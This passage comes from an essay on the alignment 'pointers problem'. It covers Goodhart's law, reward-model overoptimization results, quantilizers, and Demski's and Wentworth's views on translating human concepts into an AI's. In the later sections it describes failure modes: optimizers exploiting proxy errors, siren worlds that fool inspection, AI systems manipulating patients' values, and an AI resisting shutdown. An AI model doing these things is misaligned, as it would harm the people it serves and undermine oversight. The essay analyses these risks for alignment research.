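The most practical reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could resolve some hard cases that have a clear answer and output "ambiguous" for the rest. The AI would then choose only plans for which the answer was a clear "yes". Nobody would have to decide whether a diamond ground to dust and left in the vault is still there, because the AI could choose another plan. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict their problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers.

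The authors respond that a reporter also needs information about people's values to recognize which cases are ambiguous. Mirroring a dog would kill it, while turning it around is harmless, but nothing in the labels shows that mirroring is the change that needs care. One commenter answers that some extensions of the labels are clearly safe, such as the logical consequences of cases people have already labeled, and that the main worry is cases that are unambiguous but hidden from view. This seems right for the diamond replaced by a perfect fake, since everyone would agree that the diamond was gone if they knew what had happened.

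Current methods don't reliably identify questions without a settled answer. Canavan and colleagues combined solutions to math problems with political value claims, and no method they tested reliably gave confident scores to the math and middling scores to the political claims.

Leaving ambiguous cases unanswered also does more harm when the question is about wellbeing. A vault's owner can reject every doubtful plan, but a hospital can't avoid every patient whose condition is hard to classify. A reporter that declined to say whether the sedated patient was well could still tell his doctor whether he recognizes his family and whether he would wake up if the drug were stopped. But the doctor would have to know which questions to ask, and the dog's owner didn't know that.

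## How strong optimization moves the world outside the range where concepts agree

An AI's concept of wellbeing might match Anna's for every patient anyone has met and still fail when the AI uses it to make plans. A search for the highest-scoring plan tends to end at an unusual case, where two concepts that agree on ordinary cases may disagree.

### A small error that a search makes large

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's wellbeing depends on comfort, a, and contact with other people, b, and that whichever is lower sets the limit. A patient who has no pain but never sees anyone is doing badly, and so is one who is in agony with a room full of visitors. The true value is then

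W = min(a, b)

The AI has learned a slightly different concept, the average:

M = (a + b) / 2

M exceeds W by half the gap between a and b. In the AI's training data, every patient's comfort and contact were within 2 points of each other, so M and W never differed by more than 1. Patients typically score around 50, so an error that small would be hard to notice in a test on ordinary patients.

The hospital now gives the AI a budget of 100 for each patient. A point of comfort costs 0.9 and a point of contact costs 1.0. One patient starts with 48 points of comfort and 50 of contact, which together cost 93.2.

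| | Comfort (a) | Contact (b) | AI's score (M) | True value (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| After spending the rest on comfort | 55.6 | 50 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Plan that maximizes M | 111.1 | 0 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Plan that maximizes W | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The AI's first step helps the patient. The AI then moves money from contact to comfort, because the money that buys one point of contact can buy 1.11 points of comfort. Each of these trades raises M by about 0.06 and lowers W by 1. The patient ends up heavily sedated and alone. The AI scores this plan only 3 points higher than the one that is best for the patient.

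The same thing can happen with any learned score. A score is the true value plus an error, so a search for high scores favors both good plans and plans with large positive errors. Training removes most of the error on ordinary cases, so the large errors that remain are mostly on unusual ones.

### The types of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can destroy its connection to the goal:

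- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. A hospital that gives a prize to the ward with the best monthly scores partly rewards luck.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, and optimization pushes the world out of that range.
- **Causal.** Acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes a student's grade hasn't taught the student anything, and an AI that suppresses news of harm hasn't made anyone safer.
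- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

The hospital example is extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type into two subtypes, and the example fits the one they call model insufficiency, where a simplified rule is nearly right in the region it was learned from but fails outside it. A straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve fails in the same way. In the other subtype, the relationship itself changes past some threshold. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

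Regressional error is much less dangerous. If value and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a plan that scores 10 points above average is worth about 5 points more than average, so the plan with the higher score is still the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest type to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. It calls extremal failures especially scary because behavior can change sharply, often with little or no warning.

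### When the size of the errors matters

Noise can do more damage if it doesn't follow a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than exponentially, or formally if

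e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the bell curve. Developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its original behavior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare world models. They hope the scores are reliable for behavior close to the original.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails for heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², so the original model's error exceeds 1,000 once in a million answers, and training raises this to once in a thousand. Such errors average 2,000, so the average score rises by about 2, yet the divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training instead raises the frequency of errors above a million from once in a trillion to once in a million, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence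 is roughly 500 times smaller. In both cases the score improves and the divergence stays small, but the model is no more useful because its other answers are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded above, then relaxing the limit on divergence raises the true value without bound.

They tested two open reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. The scores looked light-tailed on text from a chat model, but were ambiguous for one model on random text. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers expect the errors to depend on the true value. They also describe a case where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre plans have any error. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre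 plans with large errors, and selecting more strongly for high scores stops producing better plans.

The errors of a mistranslated concept are unlikely to be independent noise. In the hospital example, the error is half the gap between comfort and contact, so it is largest for the patients who are worst off. The favorable theorem therefore gives little reason to trust concepts that differ systematically from ours.

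### Leaving something out

An AI's concept could also omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every attribute at once.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best arrangement has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers leave diversity and wellbeing out of the optimizer's objective because those two are hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer will end with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none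 of the other two, for a total of about 14.

The loss there is limited because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their main condition is roughly that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes steadily less valuable relative to the resources needed to increase it, and increasing it always takes some minimum amount of resources. Under this condition, optimizing any fixed objective that omits even one attribute will eventually make the person worse off than when she started, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

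The theorem covers every choice of attributes to omit, so choosing more carefully doesn't help. It also assumes that the robot optimizes its objective as far as possible. The hospital's AI had a different problem, because its concept included both comfort and contact and was wrong only about how they combine.

### Siren worlds and model splintering

A search could cover whole futures instead of budgets and return the one that looks best to people. Because people can't inspect every part of a future, some terrible futures will pass every inspection. Armstrong calls these siren worlds. A thorough enough search will find one even if nobody designed it to deceive people.

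Suppose one future in a million is a siren world, and that siren worlds always look better than honest ones. A search through 1,000 random futures has a 0.1 percent chance of returning a siren world. The chance rises to 63 percent with a million futures, and with 10 million it is practically certain. A shorter search is therefore safer, but it is also less likely to find an excellent honest future.

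Demski's clarification of *The Pointers Problem* mentions Armstrong's hypothesis that every terrible future has some flaw that would lead a person to reject it if someone explained the flaw to them. If true, this would make the problem easier, since AIs could expose siren worlds by looking for objections to one another's proposals. The hypothesis seems plausible for a sedated and lonely patient, whose situation is easy to describe. It is harder to be confident about futures that differ from ours in ways people have no words for.

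Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a broader problem, in which features that used to occur together no longer do, and a concept based on them loses its clear meaning. For example, heavy sedation leaves a patient free of pain but no longer alert or glad to see his family, so it is unclear whether he is "well".

A concept can splinter because the AI adopts a better model, as in an ontological crisis, or because the world changes while the model stays the same. Optimization makes the second cause much more likely. The easiest way to increase one feature is often to increase it without the others, so an optimizer tends to separate the features that together gave a concept its meaning.

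### Measurements on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a true score changes as a model optimizes an imperfect copy of it. Asking people for ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, to provide the true score. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, then optimized language models to get high scores from the proxies.

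They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores fit these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, the true score rises to a peak and then falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, the score is back where it started. The hospital example follows the same pattern, with W rising from 48 to 50 before falling to zero.

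Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, because simple regressional error could only have slowed the rise. They expect no adversarial effects because the GPT-3 models in the experiment were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

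Later experiments found similar problems in newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. All of the models came from the Qwen3 family. The researchers used the preferences of a larger reference judge, with 32 billion parameters, to calculate chess-style ratings for the writers. Under one trained judge, the writer's reference rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with the untrained version of the same judge had a rating of 542.

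On ordinary stories, the trained judge agreed with the reference on 83 percent of a fixed set of pairs, while the untrained version agreed on 60 percent. Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained by the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore be a poor guide to how well a concept will hold up under optimization. The two kinds of judge had different training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the lower peaks.

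Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on as many as 300,000 of its comparisons. If M now stands for the number of comparisons and K for the permitted KL divergence, the gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

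A developer who raises K above log M therefore gains nothing and risks making things worse. Because of the logarithm, extra data also helps very little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the largest achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The theory behind the formula drastically simplifies by treating answers as independent draws from a bell curve, but the formula fit the experiments closely.

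The standard of truth in these experiments was itself a learned model, which limits what they show about the pointers problem. Raychev and colleagues' reference model agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of ordinary story pairs, but nobody knows how well it matched human taste on the strange stories that optimization produced. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also leaves out any mismatch between the ratings people give and what they really want.

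### Whether concepts have to match exactly

In an essay on AIs with alien motives, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that exact agreement is unnecessary. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, such as failing to recognize a cat after changes to the picture too slight for people to notice. But they are still reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures somewhat unlike their training data. Carlsmith thinks that an AI with somewhat alien motives could similarly be safe if it behaved well in the situations it actually faced.

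People usually use classifiers on ordinary inputs. A phone that sorts photographs, for example, classifies only the pictures its owner took, and the owner isn't trying to fool it and is unlikely to do so by accident. But suppose a program generated millions of images and kept the one that the classifier rated most certain to be a cat. That image might not look like a cat at all. An AI that searches for the plan its concept rates highest is using the concept the way this program uses the classifier.

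Carlsmith accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong and optimizes them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly worthless by human standards. Carlsmith's reply therefore assumes that developers can avoid building such an AI. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, seize power or resist being shut down. They would reject these actions in themselves, whatever the consequences, and Carlsmith argues that this kind of safety tolerates more error than a long-term goal does.

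Refusals depend on concepts too, and a determined planner may find a harmful action that its concept of deception doesn't quite cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that alien motives are harder for people to predict. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than we are, and would do so only briefly, while early systems help make later ones safer.

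The reply is convincing for an AI that proposes a few plans of the sort people would think of themselves, but less so as the search widens. An AI that tries a million plans and keeps the highest-scoring one can go more badly wrong, even if its concepts are no worse and nobody gave it a long-term goal.

### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to search less. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a distribution of plans that people consider safe, such as the plans that human doctors would make. It ranks them by the AI's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

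A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the doctors. If one in a million of the doctors' plans is disastrous and q is 1 percent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, however wrong the AI's concept is. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, training made an error a thousand times more common while barely increasing the divergence, but a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could make it at most a hundred times more common.

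How much this guarantee helps depends on the starting distribution. If the doctors always kept comfort and contact within 2 points of each other, every plan the quantilizer could pick would have a true value within 1 point of its score. If the starting plans instead split the budget between comfort and contact at random, their average true value is about 26. The top 10 percent by the AI's score all spend at least 90 percent of the budget on comfort, and their average true value is 5, so the quantilizer does worse than picking a starting plan at random.

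However, the AI can't do much better than the best plans people already make. The villager's neighbors in 1700 all fought fever by sweetening the air, so choosing from the top 1 percent of their plans wouldn't have drained the marsh. A smaller q gives better plans but weakens the guarantee, and there is no general rule for how small to make it. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If an AI picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, some sequences of actions can become 10 billion times more likely. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once avoids this, but the AI then has to choose among complete plans that people might have followed.

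Developers can also limit the score rather than the search. Kwa and colleagues note that capping rewards prevents the failure they describe, but a cap can introduce another error. A stock-trading AI with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Staying where the concepts agree

An AI could search arbitrarily hard among plans that stay inside the range where its concept is known to match ours. In the hospital example, this means keeping comfort and contact within 2 points of each other. Maximizing M under that rule gives the patient 53.7 points of comfort and 51.7 of contact. The true value of this plan is 51.7, less than a point below the best possible, and the AI finds it without learning the correct formula.

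The rule works so well because it limits the quantity the error depends on. A rule that limited the length of a patient's stay would not have prevented the sedation. Someone who knew which quantity to limit would be close to knowing what was wrong with M. Without that knowledge, the AI would have to stay close to past cases in every respect that might matter, and almost any useful new treatment differs from past ones in some respect.

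Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the robot to leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits. Any gain by the robot's measure is then a real gain. The requirement is hard to meet because the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried limiting how much an AI changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Limiting overall change also rules out large improvements such as curing a disease, which changes many things.

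### Noticing departures and asking

The AI could instead check whether it has left the familiar range and, if it has, ask people what to do. For example, it could keep several concepts that all fit the past cases and ask when they disagree, without needing to know which is right. The minimum and the average of comfort and contact are the same for a plan that gives a patient equal amounts of both. For the plan with 111 points of comfort and no contact, the average is 55.6 and the minimum is 0.

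*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a practical version in which developers train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. If contact with other people never varied in the training data, all the models might leave it out and give the lonely patient similarly high scores.

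Asking people also takes their time, and more of it the further the AI goes. Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from periodically collecting new human ratings and retraining the reward model. Under simplified assumptions, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the true score, so going from 50 rounds to 100 helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later work, where repeated retraining slowed overoptimization but brought smaller gains each time.

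Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what asking could achieve in the best case. In their model, a person regularly gives the robot a new objective that mentions only the attributes she currently cares about most. Each round makes her better off if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast she can react. If the robot also leaves every other attribute alone, and each objective pairs the attribute she cares about most with the one she cares about least, the process eventually reaches the best possible state. But she has to know at every step what matters most to her, and the robot must not interfere when she changes its objective. She may also have no answer for a case where her own concept has splintered along with the AI's.

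How the AI uses the warning also matters. If it discards each plan that triggers the warning and keeps searching, a long enough search will find a bad plan that doesn't trigger it. Stopping at the first warning and waiting for an answer is safer, but an AI working on anything new would spend much of its time waiting.

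## Letting the person's own standards decide what counts as a correct translation

Most of the methods so far look for the best match between a person's variables and an AI's, and whoever designs the method decides what makes one match better than another. De Blanc, for example, chose the map with the lowest divergence. In November 2020, Demski objected to this in a comment on Wentworth's post. People also have preferences about how to handle a mismatch, so Demski thinks nobody should impose from outside a general rule for matching models.

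### The helped person's point of view

In the 2021 clarification of *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that an AI with no variable for depression naturally treats its task as translation, but the person who wants help has no particular reason to want a translation. She wants an AI that is right about depression. There may be no good translation, and in that case she would rather the AI stopped than used the least bad one.

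She could have reason to believe that it is. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree and a psychology doctorate, and who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better therapies and drugs. Many people would trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over their own, so people can have a concept without believing that they are the best at applying it.

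Demski therefore suggests that an AI tracks something Anna cares about if, according to her own beliefs, its estimates follow the truth and not merely her estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna can tell whether someone is depressed 70 percent of the time and the psychiatrist 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The psychiatrist will agree with her in only 66 percent of cases. An AI that repeated her opinion would agree with her every time but be wrong in 30 percent of cases. An AI rewarded for agreement would therefore learn to repeat her opinion.

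Anna can work out for herself whom to believe. If half the people she meets are depressed and she judges that a friend is, her probability is 0.7. When the psychiatrist disagrees, it should fall to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. If the psychiatrist had already taken her impression into account, she could simply adopt the psychiatrist's figure. Demski later made this into a general condition. Anna endorses the AI's beliefs about X if

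P_Anna(X | the AI gives X probability p) = p

The condition still requires translation, as Demski acknowledges, because Anna has to interpret some number inside the AI as a probability of X before she can apply the condition. But her beliefs, rather than a designer's formula, now determine whether the interpretation is a good one.

### Using the person's beliefs as well as her values

Demski's stronger claim is that an AI should use Anna's beliefs along with her utility function. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski proposes that when the AI's evidence is e, it should choose the action a that maximizes

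E_Anna[u(X) | the AI does a when its evidence is e]

This resembles the formula for having Anna rank the AI's actions, but here the AI does the calculation for her and she doesn't need to see the evidence. The AI uses her beliefs to evaluate a rule for acting on that evidence. For example, she can't read a brain scan, but she may favor the rule "treat whatever the scan shows" if she knows the software that reads scans has a good record.

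The usual alternative is to combine Anna's utility function with the AI's probabilities. One argument against this is that her behavior may not reveal her utilities and probabilities separately. Suppose she prepares for floods as if the probability of a flood times its importance were 1. She may think that floods have a probability of 0.1 and an importance of 10, or a probability of 0.5 and an importance of 2. If the AI substitutes its own probability of 0.3, it gets 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the result depends on which pair of numbers she holds, and her choices don't reveal that. According to Demski, no choice Anna makes, even a hypothetical one, can separate her probabilities from her utilities. A commenter replies that they differ in one way, since new information should change only the probabilities.

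The other argument is about trust. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan will do a great deal of good, people are confident that it will do harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that used its own probabilities would go ahead, but one that used people's probabilities wouldn't, as long as it knew they disagreed. Demski adds that this caution has no downside, because if Anna trusts the AI's model, an AI that starts from her beliefs will trust it too.

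Letting a person's own standards decide works well only if she trusts good models. One commenter imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how. Demski would have the AI buy the ticket only if its owner believes it is reliable about lotteries. An owner who wrongly doubts it loses the prize, just as a villager in 1700 who distrusted advice about mosquitoes would have kept the fever. Such losses are probably worth accepting while people can't check whether an AI is reliable.

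### The objection that human beliefs are bad

Demski's proposal met a lot of resistance. One commenter strongly objected to a helper that did what its owner thought best, because the point of a helper is to achieve things its owner can't foresee.

Demski answers that an AI can start from a person's beliefs without having to keep them. If Anna trusts a planning program or a learning algorithm more than she trusts herself, the AI can run it and act on the results, because that is what she would want. Her beliefs would also include views about which evidence should change her mind. In the 2020 comment, Demski says the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not simply those it could extract from their behavior or brains. People often find that something they valued doesn't exist, and the AI should learn which ways of dealing with this they approve of.

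This is a good answer to the objection that the AI would be stuck with today's mistakes, but it makes the AI's task harder. Demski concedes that people's probabilities are likely inconsistent, so the AI would have to separate their errors from their real beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in separating errors from wants. The AI's evidence may also include data that no person could understand. It would then have to judge its rules in summarized form, which can leave out what matters.

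Wei Dai questions whether an AI should learn Anna's probabilities. A more intelligent AI should work out probabilities for itself if they measure something objective about possible worlds, but it should use hers if they measure how much she cares about each world. Demski replies that if Anna knows she is confused about this, her beliefs should already allow for philosophical arguments to change them, and an AI that used her beliefs would try to find such arguments. But Demski is only partly convinced by the proposal, because a person's beliefs at one moment may contain nothing worth holding fixed forever.

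### How an AI with Anna's beliefs could do better than Anna

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the person's prior, but points out a puzzle. To infer Anna's prior and utility function from her behavior, the AI has to assume that she does nearly as well as anyone with that prior could. If the AI then uses the same prior, it is hard to see how the AI could do any better than she does.

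Kosoy answers that the AI has different inputs and actions. Suppose the villager of 1700 thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that insects carry the fever. An AI that starts from the same figure but has a microscope might make 20 independent observations, each twice as likely if insects carry the fever as if they don't. Together, these observations multiply the odds by about a million and raise the probability to 99.9 percent. The villager would have reached the same conclusion with the same microscope.

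Kosoy treats greater intelligence as a special case of better equipment by counting a programmable computer as equipment. This responds to the objection that better equipment doesn't seem to cover everything people mean by a smarter AI. A person can have beliefs about what a program would output if run, so running it and reading the output is an observation like any other. In effect, this lets the AI consider a richer set of hypotheses than the person can.

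The puzzle seems solved for an ideal reasoner, but for a real person, much depends on how her prior connects a program's output to the things she cares about. The villager might accept a machine's arithmetic but have no opinion about whether its simulation of a marsh is evidence about fevers. The AI also has to know her prior, and real people's behavior isn't close to optimal for any prior.

### Translation that can report an error

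Replying to Demski, Wentworth accepts that the best possible solution would include an account of how people should deal with mismatches, but rejects the idea that there is probably no general way to find correspondences between models. A method would only need to report an error when it found no counterpart, instead of returning a wrong one. If natural abstractions work as Wentworth expects, errors would be rare, and people would have to settle only those cases by reflection.

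Wentworth would add a communication prior, an assumption that the person is trying to tell the AI something, to help with the remaining imprecision. If a hospital's managers ask for more "wellbeing", the AI should consider that they could have written "comfort" and didn't, so they probably meant more than comfort. Wentworth thinks that this, together with values that leave some options unranked and a way to handle uncertainty about logic, would probably bring an AI close enough that its remaining errors could be corrected. Demski thinks the AI needs to understand communication, but worries that building in one model of it would prevent the AI from learning a better one.

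The two positions have moved closer since 2020. In reply to Demski's clarification, Wentworth wrote that everyone probably has to rely at some level on models that humans believe track what people care about. Demski wrote a long and favorable review of *Condensation*, whose main theorem describes when two minds' concepts must roughly correspond. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski hopes for a formalism that can define concepts such as agency and alignment and handle changes of ontology "natively", and cites Eisenstat's theory as the main reason for this hope.

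### A word that covers three things

Suppose a hospital's AI discovers that "wellbeing" covers three quantities, which are a patient's mood, company and control over daily life. In every past record they rose and fell together. The hospital can now afford either a drug that improves only mood or a visiting program that improves only company. These are invented figures for the two options:

| | Mood | Company | Control | Gain if all three count equally | Gain if company counts double |
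|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +6 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Visitors | 0 | +4 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If the three quantities were always equal, any weights that add up to 1 would fit the records perfectly, so the records can't determine which option is better.

Wentworth's method should report an error here, because "wellbeing" has many equally good counterparts and they lead to different choices. An AI using the method could still approve a plan that raised all three quantities, but it would consult people about choosing between the drug and the visitors. The managers' use of "wellbeing" suggests that they care about more than mood, but it doesn't determine how the AI should weight the three quantities.

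The method might fail to detect the problem. If it checks only how well a translation fits past cases, it would report no error and buy the drug, because equal weights fit those cases perfectly. Nobody has a reliable test for telling a real counterpart from a coincidental one, as Sutter and colleagues' experiments with flexible maps made clear. A long enough search for plans could also find a way around the method's warning, as it could with any warning.

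Demski's approach starts with what the patients would accept as a good way to decide. They might trust the judgment of people who have lived through both isolation and low mood, and the AI would then try to learn what those people conclude. They might prefer to stop using the word "wellbeing" and talk about the three quantities separately. If they endorsed no way of deciding, the AI should presumably leave the choice to them. There may also be no weights to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Both approaches therefore need to allow for the answer that neither option is better.

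The weak point in Demski's approach is trust. A review article, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behavior. An AI could win the patients' trust with a warm manner without getting better at judging how they are. It could also talk them into caring mostly about mood, which is easier to improve, and they would then sincerely endorse the drug. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a standard based only on whether an AI satisfies people's expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want.

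Demski considers some defenses. The AI could always serve the patients' values as they are at that moment, so that it would gain nothing by changing them later. But then its goal would change whenever their values did. It could instead serve the values they had when someone switched it on, but then it might resist if they changed their minds and wanted to shut it down.

Demski prefers an idea, probably Armstrong's, of having the AI plan as if it couldn't manipulate people's values. Someone would have to define which influences count as manipulation, and the AI's predictions could become strange. For example, if two patients hear the same speech and the AI must treat one of them as immune to it, the AI will plan for them to react differently even though they will react the same way. And if people would adopt any values the AI suggested, ignoring its influence would leave it serving a mixture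 of all the values it might have suggested.

People might also be mistaken in what they endorse today, even if nobody has manipulated them. A child may resent math homework and later be grateful for it. Demski nonetheless thinks that anyone who built a superintelligence to override people's endorsement in selected cases would be forcing their own guess about values on everyone else.

A theory of when one mind should trust another is still missing. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research mentoring program MATS, Demski now studies this with two logical inductors, which are mathematical models of reasoners with limited computing power that gradually improve their probabilities, including those for unproved mathematical statements. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress by AI, and Demski asks when the first should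 trust the second. The work starts with an agent that trusts itself, which is already difficult, and Demski tells prospective MATS fellows that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how to argue that one agent can trust another.

In the hospital, both approaches leave the final choice to people, but they differ in the cases that look easy. Wentworth's AI would settle those by itself, so a false match could go unnoticed. Demski's AI would depend on people's beliefs even there, which gives a manipulative AI more to gain from changing those beliefs.

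### Aligning concepts before values

Some researchers want AIs to learn a person's concepts before, or together with, her values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard to a fast-food restaurant outside it. The only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she sees the city as it is will conclude that she prefers fast food.

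Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things at once, what Alice wants and how she simplifies the city in her head. They also apply a limit from earlier research to how much the ordinary method can lose by comparison:

γR / (1 − γ)² × d

R is the largest possible reward, d is the largest difference between how the world responds to her actions and how she thinks it does, and γ is how much each step's reward counts relative to the one before. The factor multiplying R and d is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. So a small misunderstanding of how Alice sees the city could matter a great deal over a long plan, although the formula gives only the worst case.

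They tested both methods in simulated mazes where some walkers didn't notice the shortcuts. In the hardest case, a walker reached her favorite goal in only one of three mazes, because in the other two it could be reached only by shortcuts she didn't notice. The ordinary method inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred her preference correctly. The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to the joint method's.

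This supports Demski's view that an AI has to take account of beliefs to learn values. But the observer in these mazes has the full map, and Alice's picture of the city is a simpler version of that map. In the pointers problem, the AI may lack the person's concept altogether, and it couldn't learn the concept by noticing which details the person ignores.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) generalize the idea in *Concept Alignment*, arguing that people and AIs must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It accepts that current training methods work where people and AIs already represent a situation in compatible ways. Where they don't, an AI would first have to estimate which representation its answer uses and show this in a form that suits the user.

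*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher, to build an AI whose latent variables are statements in ordinary language. The AI's task is to estimate how probable each statement is. Anna could then read the variable "her friend is happy" without searching for it. As with the English descriptions of activations, she would still need some assurance that the AI uses the words as she does.

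Putting concepts first works for the bakery, because whether a door is locked does not depend on what Alice wants. It works less well for the claim "this patient is well" when the patient is cheerful but isolated and has no say in his care. Doctors who agree on those facts may still disagree about whether he is well, and their disagreement is partly about how much company and control matter.
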